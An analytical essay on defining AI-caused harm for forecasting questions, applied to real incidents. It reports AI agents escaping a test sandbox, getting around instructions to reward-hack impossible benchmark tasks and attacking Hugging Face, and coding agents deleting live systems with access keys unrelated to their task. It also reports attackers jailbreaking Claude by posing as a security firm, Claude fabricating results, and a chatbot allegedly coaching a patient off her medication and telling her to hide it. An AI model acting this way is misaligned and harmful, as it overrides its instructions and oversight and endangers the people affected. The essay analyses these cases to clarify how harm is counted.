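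Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, solve this by building on Halpern's definition of a cause. Roughly, an event harms someone if it caused an outcome that was worse for them than both an alternative and a default level of wellbeing. The nurse never gave her dose, and the definition lets us hold that fact fixed, so the agent caused the death. Death is below any reasonable default, so the agent harmed the patient.

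When harm is measured against a default level, a missed opportunity doesn't automatically count as harm. If an AI booking system could have offered someone an unusually early appointment but offered the standard one, they are worse off than they might have been, but the system didn't harm them if the standard wait is the default. This distinction is useful for an incident database, but somebody still has to choose the default. For a self-driving car, it could be the safety of an average driver, a careful driver or the best car on the market, and manufacturers would have good reason to dispute the choice.

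### When the harm appears only in the total

Sometimes nobody can tell which individual harms the AI caused. Suppose that, without a certain chatbot, ten in every million of its users would die by suicide in a year, and that with it the figure is 12. If the chatbot prevented no deaths, the share of the deaths that it caused is

$$\frac{12-10}{12}\approx 17\%.$$

If a chatbot has 100 million users and 1,200 of them die instead of 1,000, it has caused 200 deaths, but no one can identify which ones. Unless further evidence distinguishes one death from the rest, each has an 83% chance of having happened anyway, so none passes a test that requires the AI to have probably made the difference.

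The error can go the other way too. The table keeps the original ten deaths per million and varies the number with the chatbot.

| Deaths per million with the chatbot | Share that it caused | Extra deaths among 100 million users | Deaths that pass "probably" one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | 200 | 0 |
| 19 | 47% | 900 | 0 |
| 21 | 52% | 1,100 | 2,100 |

As the rate goes from 19 to 21, the number of extra deaths rises by about a fifth, but the number of deaths that pass the test jumps from none to all 2,100, including 1,000 that would have happened anyway. Judging deaths one at a time is therefore a poor way to estimate the total number of extra deaths, whether their share is above or below 50%.

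The 17% figure assumes that the chatbot prevented no deaths, which may well be false, since some people might get help from it. If it prevented five deaths per million and caused seven, the total would still rise from ten to 12, but the chatbot would have caused seven of the 12, or 58%, and every death would pass the test. So 17% is the lowest share consistent with these rates. The calculation also assumes that the baseline of ten per million applies to these users, but people who talk to a chatbot for hours may have been at higher risk to begin with.

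The same problem can arise in a single case. Atherton and McGregor mention a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If the delay raised a patient's risk of death from 50% to 60% and the patient died, the chance that the delay made the difference is again about 17%. Some courts deal with this in medical cases by compensating patients for the lost chance of survival. The AI Incident Database can record the obstruction as the harm, because the robotaxi certainly caused that, but a forecasting question that counts deaths can't count the obstruction instead.

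The database handles the chatbot case less well. Atherton and McGregor classify a source as an issue if it reports only a raised risk or a statistical disparity, without identifiable events. The database might therefore record all 200 extra deaths as one issue and no incidents, unless conversation logs showed that the chatbot had pushed particular people towards suicide. Such logs would raise the probability that the chatbot caused those deaths and lower it for the others.

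A question writer could instead apply the but-for test to the total, by asking whether at least 100 fewer people would have died without the AI. For the chatbot, the answer would be Yes. This approach requires good data on similar people who didn't use the chatbot. It suits a question about cumulative harm better than one like Eterevsky's, which requires a single event. His example of a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves seems to require evidence about each of them.

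### Why a strict definition needs more than this

A strict definition, which requires harm to follow directly from an AI's decisions, still needs the counterfactual test, because a decision can lead directly to deaths without making anything worse. Suppose an AI pilot loses both engines to birds and lands on a river, where 100 passengers drown. Their deaths follow directly from its decision to land there. If every human pilot would have lost at least as many people, the crash is not evidence that AI pilots are dangerous, but the definition would still count it unless it also required a comparison with those pilots.

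The test should compare the AI with whoever would otherwise have done the job, and it should keep backup causes as they actually were. With those two additions, it belongs in any strict definition, but it is a weak filter by itself. It includes the AI that booked the fatal appointment, which is why Eterevsky also requires the harm to be a direct consequence. It also includes a murder in which the nurse could have found the lethal dose only with a chatbot's help, so a definition that excludes misuse needs a separate rule to do so.

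The infusion pump death in the code version of the hospital example also meets this test. If the programmer had got the unit conversion right, the patient would have received 1 mg and lived, just as if the agent had left the doctor's order alone. The two deaths were equally avoidable, and the only reason to exclude the pump death is that the pump's software isn't AI.

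## Ordinary software, narrow models and advanced AI

To exclude the infusion pump, a resolver needs a definition of AI that the pump's software doesn't meet. Two published definitions probably exclude it, but they also include tools that few people now think of as AI.

### What makes something an AI system

The OECD's member countries define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, provided they can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system must have an objective, which can be implicit. The definition requires no particular level of autonomy or of adaptation after release.

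The OECD's blog post *What is AI?* lists speech recognition among the typical applications of AI. It also notes that optical character recognition uses "textbook AI methods", even though the general public no longer regards it as AI.

The post even counts systems that learn nothing as AI. One example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Engineers gave it the rules of the game, and it found good moves by working out what could happen next. Another is a driving system with a human-written rule to stop at red lights. The post acknowledges that AI and other software lie on a continuum, with "no clear red line" between them.

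The pump is near the far end of that continuum. Its program multiplies and divides by numbers a programmer chose, so calling the result an inference is a stretch. A pump that set doses from blood tests, using several hundred rules supplied by doctors, would be much harder to exclude. The EU's AI Act has a very similar definition, but one of its recitals would exclude both pumps, because it says the definition shouldn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people to carry out operations automatically.

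For the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor define AI as capabilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, including perception, classification and language understanding. Their definition doesn't mention OCR or speech recognition, but reading handwriting and recognising speech clearly involve perception.

The OCR model that misread the dose is therefore an AI system under both definitions, while Eterevsky's strict definition explicitly excludes OCR. The OECD post says that people may need additional criteria to narrow the OECD definition for a particular use.

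### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of July 19, 2024 is a good test of the boundary between AI-caused incidents and ordinary software failures because it was a single event, it did enormous damage, and the company responsible published a detailed explanation.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs to a feature of its Windows security software. The company added the feature in February 2024 to detect a certain kind of attack. A definitions file listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it.

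The July update required a specific value there, so the program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, accessed memory it shouldn't have, and crashed Windows. A separate program that checks updates had approved this one because it was also written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), but computers that had already received it kept crashing until somebody repaired them.

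Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published five days after the event, reported that about a quarter of the Fortune 500 suffered disruption, at an average cost of $43.6 million each. The total is an early estimate from a cyber insurer, but the outage was easily large enough to count. The estimate is more than five times Eterevsky's threshold, and it leaves out smaller companies, hospitals abroad and passengers whose flights didn't leave.

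The CrowdStrike outage doesn't count as an AI-caused incident because no learned model took part in the failure. CrowdStrike's product does contain machine-learning models, but the company describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from them. The outage therefore doesn't qualify for the AI Incident Database either.

The OECD's definition is less clear-cut here. The faulty update contained engineers' rules for recognising attackers' behaviour, and the OECD accepts rule-based systems. Someone could therefore argue that the detection software was an AI system, that it malfunctioned and that the outage was an AI incident. The argument is technically defensible but hard to take seriously. The software crashed because it read past the end of a list, which would have crashed a payroll program in the same way, and not because it mistook an innocent program for an attack. A resolver can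 avoid the argument by asking whether the step that failed needed AI.

### The 2010 flash crash

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is a slightly harder case, because the software was making trades. According to the US market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a large fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In each period, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute:

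$$\text{sales}_t = 0.09 \times \text{volume}_{t-1}.$$

The fund had set the program to ignore price and time. Other automated traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume. In response, the program sold faster, although prices were already falling. The Dow Jones index dropped almost 1,000 points during the day and recovered most of that loss within minutes of its low.

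The fund's program made no predictions about the market, so it had none of the capabilities that Atherton and McGregor list. Yet the AI Incident Database gives a flash crash as an example of an incident. The crash can still count if some of the other traders' programs used learned models, but the fund's selling rule alone shouldn't be enough.

Eterevsky's criteria on Manifold exclude the flash crash on different grounds, because the market soon recovered and one trader's loss was another's gain. His wording even refers to "an AI" causing a crash like the one in 2010. So if a selling rule this simple permanently destroyed $2 billion, his reason for excluding temporary crashes would no longer apply. The resolver would have to rely on the requirement that the AI be "sufficiently advanced", which a rule based on a fixed percentage surely doesn't meet.

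### If a chatbot had written the bug

When a trader wondered whether ChatGPT had written the CrowdStrike bug, Eterevsky was reluctant to blame AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. Attributing the outage to AI could also be difficult because CrowdStrike's analysis found several mistakes: the wrong number of inputs, a missing check on the length of the list, a faulty approval program and tests that never included a specific value in the 21st field. Correcting any one would probably have prevented the outage. If a chatbot had written only the code with the missing check, the AI would pass the but-for test, but so would the people who made the other mistakes.

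The faulty code came out in February, but the update that set off the crash was configuration data from July. A question about AI-written code would have to specify whether such data counts as code.

Eterevsky's comparison with autocomplete made sense when models mostly finished lines that a programmer had started. At some AI laboratories, models now write most new code, and people direct and approve the work. If human review is enough to keep an outage from counting as AI-caused, his rule will exclude almost every failure of this code, no matter how little of it the reviewers wrote.

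Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* takes nearly the opposite approach. For one of its options, a cybersecurity incident caused by AI-written code, it requires official confirmation that an AI wrote the erroneous code. It doesn't require proof that the incident couldn't have happened otherwise, because that would take too much speculation. This rule is easier to apply, but at a company where models write nearly all the code, nearly every damaging software error would count as an AI incident.

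Rules based on human review or authorship can both miscount the outages that AI adds. Suppose a company has ten serious outages a year from coding errors, all made by people. Models then take over 80% of the coding, and their code fails 50% more often than people's. The company now has 14 outages a year, two from people's code and 12 from the models' code, so the change added four. None of the 14 count as AI-caused under a strict human-review rule if somebody reviewed all the code, while 12 count under an authorship rule. If the models had been as reliable as people, the change would have added no outages, but eight would still count as AI-caused under the authorship rule.

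As with the chatbot deaths, nobody could identify the four extra ones, but the comparison shows how to read headline figures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code. That could be true even if AI had made software more reliable overall, because organisations had outages before they used AI code.

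### Amazon's outages

Two disputes at Amazon show how much real cases can differ from a programmer submitting a chatbot's code. In the first, part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Financial Times reporting described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent work without intervening.

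Amazon publicly rejected this account. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it.

These two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because bad access controls explain only how the deletion was possible, not why it happened. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, though most would presumably have looked for a less drastic fix. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

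If the Financial Times is right, nobody reviewed what Kiro did, so Eterevsky's answer about reviewed code doesn't apply. His answer about neglected checks fits better and favors Yes, but the harm was too small for the outage to have resolved his question. The outage would probably fall outside the AI Incident Database too, since Atherton and McGregor don't accept routine downtime without a serious effect on somebody.

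The second dispute concerns Amazon's retail website, which had four severe failures in one week in March 2026. One locked shoppers out of checkout for about six hours. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for.

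Amazon says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let a user error spread further than they should have. That explains only the size of the outage. By Amazon's own account, the mistake began with the AI's advice, as it did for the nurse who asked a language model for a dose.

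A rule about who reviewed the code does not cover this case, because the AI supplied advice and no code. The scale was larger than in December. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 120,000 lost orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5, but does not show which outage involved the AI tool. Even 6.3 million lost orders would add up to $1 billion only if each cost Amazon about $160, and many shoppers probably came back later.

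Coding agents can also do damage without anyone approving a line of code. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and deleted a storage volume without being told to. It used an access key unrelated to the task. The most recent backup the company could recover was three months old.

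If this account is accurate, the PocketOS case meets every part of the strict definition except the amount of harm. The founder was also at fault for not realising that the backups were in the same volume as the data, but no human had the chance to reject the deletion. As coding tools increasingly run software as well as write it, Eterevsky's answer about reviewed code will cover a smaller share of important failures.

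### Mistakes in medical transcription

Speech recognition is on Eterevsky's list of excluded tools, and doctors have dictated notes to it for many years. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, found errors in 7.4% of the words in the software's first drafts. The error rate fell to 0.4% after professional transcriptionists reviewed the drafts. About one in 18 of the original errors was clinically significant.

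Mistakes like these fit the idea of a simple narrow tool. The software transcribes a word wrongly or leaves one out, as a human typist might, and a careful reader can often spot the error because the text makes no sense.

Newer systems can also invent content. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, can produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke, because it predicts each piece of the transcript from the audio and the text so far. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts tested. It classifies 38% of these inventions as harmful, for instance because they added violence or made false claims about people. Speakers with long pauses were affected more, including people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

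The recordings in that test didn't come from medical appointments, so the 1% may not apply to a clinic. But the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool built on Whisper. It also described a transcript from researchers' tests in which the model had inserted a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Documented errors are weaker evidence than documented injuries, but a made-up drug or dose could hurt somebody.

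Suppose one did, and the same fault killed enough patients to meet a question's threshold. Eterevsky's criteria would exclude the deaths if "speech recognition" refers to the task. The deaths might count if the resolver looked at the technology instead, which has more in common with a chatbot than with the dictation software of 20 years ago. Many medical products also pass the transcript to a large language model that writes the clinical note, so a wrong dose in the note could come from either model.

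The most sensible approach is to sort cases by the kind of error. If the doctor says "one milligram" and the system writes "ten", it has made a transcription error, and the strict definition should exclude the case whichever model was used. If the doctor never mentioned a drug and the system prescribes one, it has done much more than transcribe. Telling the two apart requires the recording, and the tool that the Associated Press described deleted its recordings. The AI Incident Database can include both cases because its editors treat the whole arrangement as one AI system.

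### Four readings of "sufficiently advanced"

Question writers could also try to define "sufficiently advanced" precisely, but each of the four obvious ways to do so fails in some cases.

#### Generality

A system could count as advanced if it can do many unrelated tasks. This definition excludes OCR and includes chatbots, which is roughly what Eterevsky seems to want. But if the hospital replaced its OCR software with a general language model, and that model missed the decimal point in "1.0 mg", the death would now count, even though the mistake and its consequences would be the same. The definition also wrongly excludes an AI that can fly an aircraft and do nothing else.

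#### Training compute

Lawmakers often prefer to measure how much computation went into training a model, because it is a number that a developer can calculate in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. For a typical language model, a good approximation is

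$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold. Yet a model of this size can hold a conversation and operate software, so a question that used the EU's number could exclude the hospital agent that changed the order.

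The threshold could also include systems that it shouldn't. The EU applies it only to general-purpose models. If a forecasting question borrowed the threshold without that condition, a speech recogniser trained on an enormous archive of recordings could qualify, even if it did nothing except transcribe. The threshold also becomes a poorer guide over time, as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

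#### Autonomy

The OECD post describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. A question could require that the AI acted without a person approving the action. This would cover much of what worries people about agents, but it would also cover plenty of conventional software. In October 2018, flight-control software on a Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and all 189 people on board died. The software contained no learned model, but if autonomy were the test, it would count as advanced AI and the crash would pass a threshold of 100 deaths.

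Amazon's much larger cloud outage of October 2025 is similar. It lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Requiring autonomy also excludes two of Eterevsky's own examples. An AI that designs a building doesn't construct it, and a chatbot that persuades people to kill themselves takes no action except to send them messages.

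#### A list of models

A list of named models would be the easiest reading to apply, and traders would not have to guess what the resolver thinks of a system. But a list from 2024 would exclude every model developers have released since, making it unworkable for a question that runs to 2030. It would also include trivial uses of a listed model, such as a shop's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours to an ambulance crew looking for a defibrillator.

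Names can also be unreliable identifiers. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product from 2022 may be technically quite different from one with the same name in 2026. Products can also contain other companies' models. The agent in the PocketOS case was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so a list would have to specify which of the two names matters. In many other cases, nobody outside the company knows which model a product uses.

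### A pilot that can only fly

Eterevsky excludes narrow models but counts the crash of an AI-piloted aircraft. At first sight, this is a contradiction, because developers could build such a pilot solely for flying.

Eterevsky excludes a "simple narrow-purpose ML model", so a narrow model might still count if it isn't simple. Deep Blue could only play chess, but it played better than almost any human. Flying an aircraft through a storm is also a single task, but it involves a long series of decisions with lives at stake.

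This reading makes the criteria consistent, but the resolver has to decide what "simple" means. If it refers to the model's size or design, Whisper isn't simple, and speech recognition shouldn't be on the list. If it refers to the job, both of Eterevsky's excluded examples make sense, because reading text and transcribing speech only convert information from one form to another, while an AI pilot chooses what to do. The second interpretation is better, and it also fits how he treats the other examples on his list.

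Self-driving cars are a useful test case because they combine all three kinds of technology. Learned models may identify pedestrians, a hand-written rule may stop the car at a red light, and conventional code may control the brakes. If the car hits a pedestrian because its camera system misclassified her as a shadow, the crash should count. The camera system made a perception error, like an OCR error, but the crash followed from the whole system's decision to keep driving. A crash caused by a bug in the brake code should not count.

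Question writers and editors draw the boundary for cars in different places. The Manifold question about incidents in 2025 accepts any level of self-driving, as long as investigators attribute the accident to that function. Its separate rule for autonomous equipment requires machine learning to be the reason for the incident, so a conventional computer-controlled cutting machine doesn't count. Atherton and McGregor include both self-driving and driver assistance, but tell editors to label them by whether a human is still responsible for watching the road, not by marketing names. Distinguishing the two this way would suit a strict question quite well, because a robotaxi makes the decisions a driver would make, while a lane-keeping system does much less.

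### Should narrow tools count?

The main reason to exclude narrow tools is that they are so common. Phones, cameras, banks and hospitals routinely use small learned models, so a question that counted every incident involving one would probably resolve Yes quite soon.

Errors in narrow software are also easier to guard against. A hospital knows roughly how often its OCR software misreads a number, and it can require a second person to check every dose. A general agent's failures are much less predictable because the agent can do so many things. Someone who wants early warning of this new kind of risk has a good reason to leave out errors like the OCR misreadings.

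The first argument against excluding narrow models is that deaths matter just as much when a small model causes them. Narrow systems can also control powerful machines. In 2023, a robot crushed a man, reportedly because its sensors failed to distinguish him from a box. The 2025 Manifold question's creator discusses this case and says that a similar death would count, even though a system that sorts boxes is about as narrow as AI gets. A target-recognition model in a weapon could be just as narrow and kill far more people.

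The exclusion will also get harder to apply as companies combine models. Suppose a doctor says "one milligram", a speech recogniser writes "ten", and the hospital's agent enters the order. The narrow model made the original error, but the agent accepted a dose that any pharmacist would have questioned. Eterevsky's criteria refer to "the system at fault", which implies that there is only one.

For a strict question, the best compromise is to exclude copying errors and include errors of judgement, whatever the size of the model. That would count the AI pilot and the weapon but not a misread form, even if a very large model had read it. It would also count the agent's failure to question the dose, provided that checking orders was part of its job. If its only job was to enter whatever the doctor dictated, the resolver would again have to decide how much judgement the hospital had actually handed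 over.

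## Recent events under each definition

In an invented case, the author can decide whether the hospital's agent was supposed to question a dose, but most of the evidence about real events comes from companies, victims and lawyers who have a stake in what people think caused the harm. Four events show how the definitions work with such evidence: a break-in by AI agents during a test, a spying campaign, deaths that families blame on a chatbot, and a fatal crash of a self-driving car.

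This section uses Eterevsky's criteria as the strict definition, the two Metaculus questions as the malfunction definition, and the AI Incident Database's rules as the broad one. None of the four events is known to have caused anywhere near 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the first question is whether each would count if it had done enough harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program. The agents ran in closed-off environments and were supposed to work alone.

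According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, some of the agents gained access to the public internet starting on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

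Many of the agents had a task that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to get a passing score without solving it, which led them to Hugging Face.

#### An order or a malfunction

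People told these agents to hack something, and OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them. One could therefore argue that the agents were following an order, though they took it too far.

The agents' instructions didn't call for an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specific weakness in its target and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction extensively and went to great lengths to get around it. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined the attack anyway.

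Some of the agents may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. But no person wrote those assignments, so the exclusion for harm that a person ordered doesn't apply.

The agents' actions fit the malfunction definition even though, in a sense, their training had taught them to act this way. OpenAI discovered that it had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating and for exploiting parts of their environment they weren't meant to touch. But the definition depends on what people intended, and OpenAI plainly didn't intend this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

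Accounts differ on why the agents acted as they did. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The reason matters for preventing a repeat, but it doesn't change how the event is classified, because nobody had asked the agents to do any of these things in ways that harmed Hugging Face.

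#### Whether OpenAI was negligent

The two Metaculus questions also exclude disasters caused by human negligence, and OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI, by May 26 agents had used a shared software service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The service failed on July 4, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it.

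Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warning signs. California's attorney general went further when he sued OpenAI in November. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state's allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

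OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5 and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. When it restarted the tests on July 7, the agents found a different, previously unknown weakness. The earlier fix and the novelty of the second weakness make OpenAI look less reckless, but the alert in June came from the same benchmark and responders let the test continue. A resolver could reasonably call this a failure to monitor the AI properly, which is the kind of negligence that the Metaculus criteria mention.

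So the break-in fits the malfunction definition only if the resolver disregards OpenAI's response to the warnings. Excluding it would be odd, because hundreds of agents ignored their instructions and attacked another company, and people who want a forecast of malfunctions presumably want to know about that. Potts's version excludes only deliberate human guidance, so it would include the break-in.

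The strict definition is easier to apply. The harm followed directly from the agents' actions, nobody reviewed those actions first, and the models were certainly advanced. Even if the test counts as an order, the agents did the planning, which is what matters to Eterevsky. The break-in therefore meets all of his criteria except the amount of harm, and it also meets the broad definition.

#### How much damage it did

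OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the source, reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face later concluded that the agents had accessed five datasets and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

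None of these accounts gives a dollar value for the harm. The closest figure is in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), which reports a demand that OpenAI had not agreed to. The amount Hugging Face demanded isn't necessarily the amount it lost. Even a $100 million loss would be only a tenth of Eterevsky's threshold, and it would fall just short of Manifold's loss-of-control question for 2026, which requires more than $100 million in damage.

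The fines California is seeking wouldn't help a resolver either, because they depend on how many violations the state proves, not on the losses from the break-in. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK also reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those weren't 80 successful attacks, and Eterevsky wouldn't add separate incidents together anyway.

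### The espionage campaign of 2025

The second event also involved AI agents breaking into computers, but people directed them to do it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

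The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

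These facts come almost entirely from Anthropic, which could see what its own model did but not everything else the attackers did. The percentages are therefore less certain than they look. Anthropic inferred the degree of autonomy from the speed and volume of requests, and a figure for "tactical work" excludes anything the group did elsewhere, such as deciding which secrets to steal.

#### Planning and approval

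When people request a disaster, Eterevsky's verdict depends on who planned it. In this case, Claude worked out how to get into each network, but people chose the networks and approved each major step. Because both did some of the planning, this is the kind of in-between case he would void.

His cyberattack example points more clearly towards No, because it requires an attack that wouldn't be possible without the AI. The group mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic compares Claude's contribution to the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, which suggests that a state willing to pay for such teams could have broken into the same organisations without Claude, but more slowly. The AI made requests faster than any person could, but that doesn't mean the attack required it. If a campaign like this caused $1 billion in losses, he would probably have to choose between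 No and void.

Human approval matters even more under Carlini's "primary cause" test. The operators reviewed what the model had found and authorised the attacks, so they are legally and morally at fault.

#### The attackers' intentions

The malfunction definition excludes the campaign because Claude did what its operators wanted. They got it to comply by falsely claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The campaign went against Anthropic's intentions, but most misuse does, and that alone doesn't make it a malfunction.

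The only part of the event that fits the word "malfunction" reduced the harm. Anthropic found that Claude frequently exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. These errors forced the attackers to check everything Claude told them and made the campaign less effective.

The campaign is an incident under the AI Incident Database's broad definition, because Atherton and McGregor explicitly include malicious use and the intrusions would probably not have happened in substantially the same way if people had done all the work. It does not meet the malfunction definition, because the operators intended the intrusions, and it is a borderline case under the strict definition.

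### Deaths that families blame on ChatGPT

In the chatbot cases, people agree that somebody died but disagree about why. Two lawsuits against OpenAI illustrate different parts of the problem.

#### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who had had epilepsy since she was 14, died in February 2026, two days after her last dose of an anti-seizure drug. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT designed a schedule that cut her daily dose from 400 mg to zero over about 25 days without a doctor's approval. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports further allegations that the chatbot told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test.

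The case closely resembles the advice version of the hospital example, except that the patient consulted the model herself. If the complaint is accurate, the model chose the doses, which is the kind of judgement Eterevsky's criteria are meant to cover.

The family still has to establish two causal links. One is that Wan would have kept taking the drug without ChatGPT. Her neurologist said he wouldn't have considered taking her off it, so she probably would have stayed on it if she had relied on a doctor's advice instead of the chatbot's. If she had relied on neither, she might have stopped by herself, perhaps more abruptly.

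The other link is between stopping the drug and her death. According to the complaint, the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her drug level was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. People with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medicine, so the recorded cause doesn't establish that stopping the drug caused her death, but the low level makes the family's explanation more plausible.

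In its response, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn, but neither accepted nor denied that the model caused her death. When IBTimes UK reported the lawsuit, the company had not yet answered in court and the allegations were unproven.

#### Adam Raine

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in 2025 and produced records of his conversations with ChatGPT, which they say encouraged him to take his life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's response that, to the extent the harm can be attributed to any cause, it resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and other improper use of ChatGPT.

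A resolver should be careful with the word "misuse". OpenAI seems to mean that Adam used the product in ways it didn't permit or intend, not that he set out to harm others, as the spies did. Excluding a teenager's suicide for that kind of misuse would also exclude the deaths in Eterevsky's example of a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, since OpenAI could say the same about every one of them.

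OpenAI argues that Adam's conduct contributed to his death "in part", which does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed too. A contribution is enough under the broad definition, but Carlini's test would require deciding whether Adam or ChatGPT was primarily at fault.

Neither the Raine case nor the Wan case appears to have produced a court ruling on causation. Both therefore count as allegations in a forecasting question, even though the deaths and at least some of the conversations are well documented. The AI Incident Database can already include them as alleged harm.

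#### Working as designed

If courts accept the families' accounts, both deaths would meet every requirement of the strict definition except the number of deaths. Whether they meet the malfunction definition is harder to decide, partly because of an argument that Wan's parents themselves make.

The family's lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medication.

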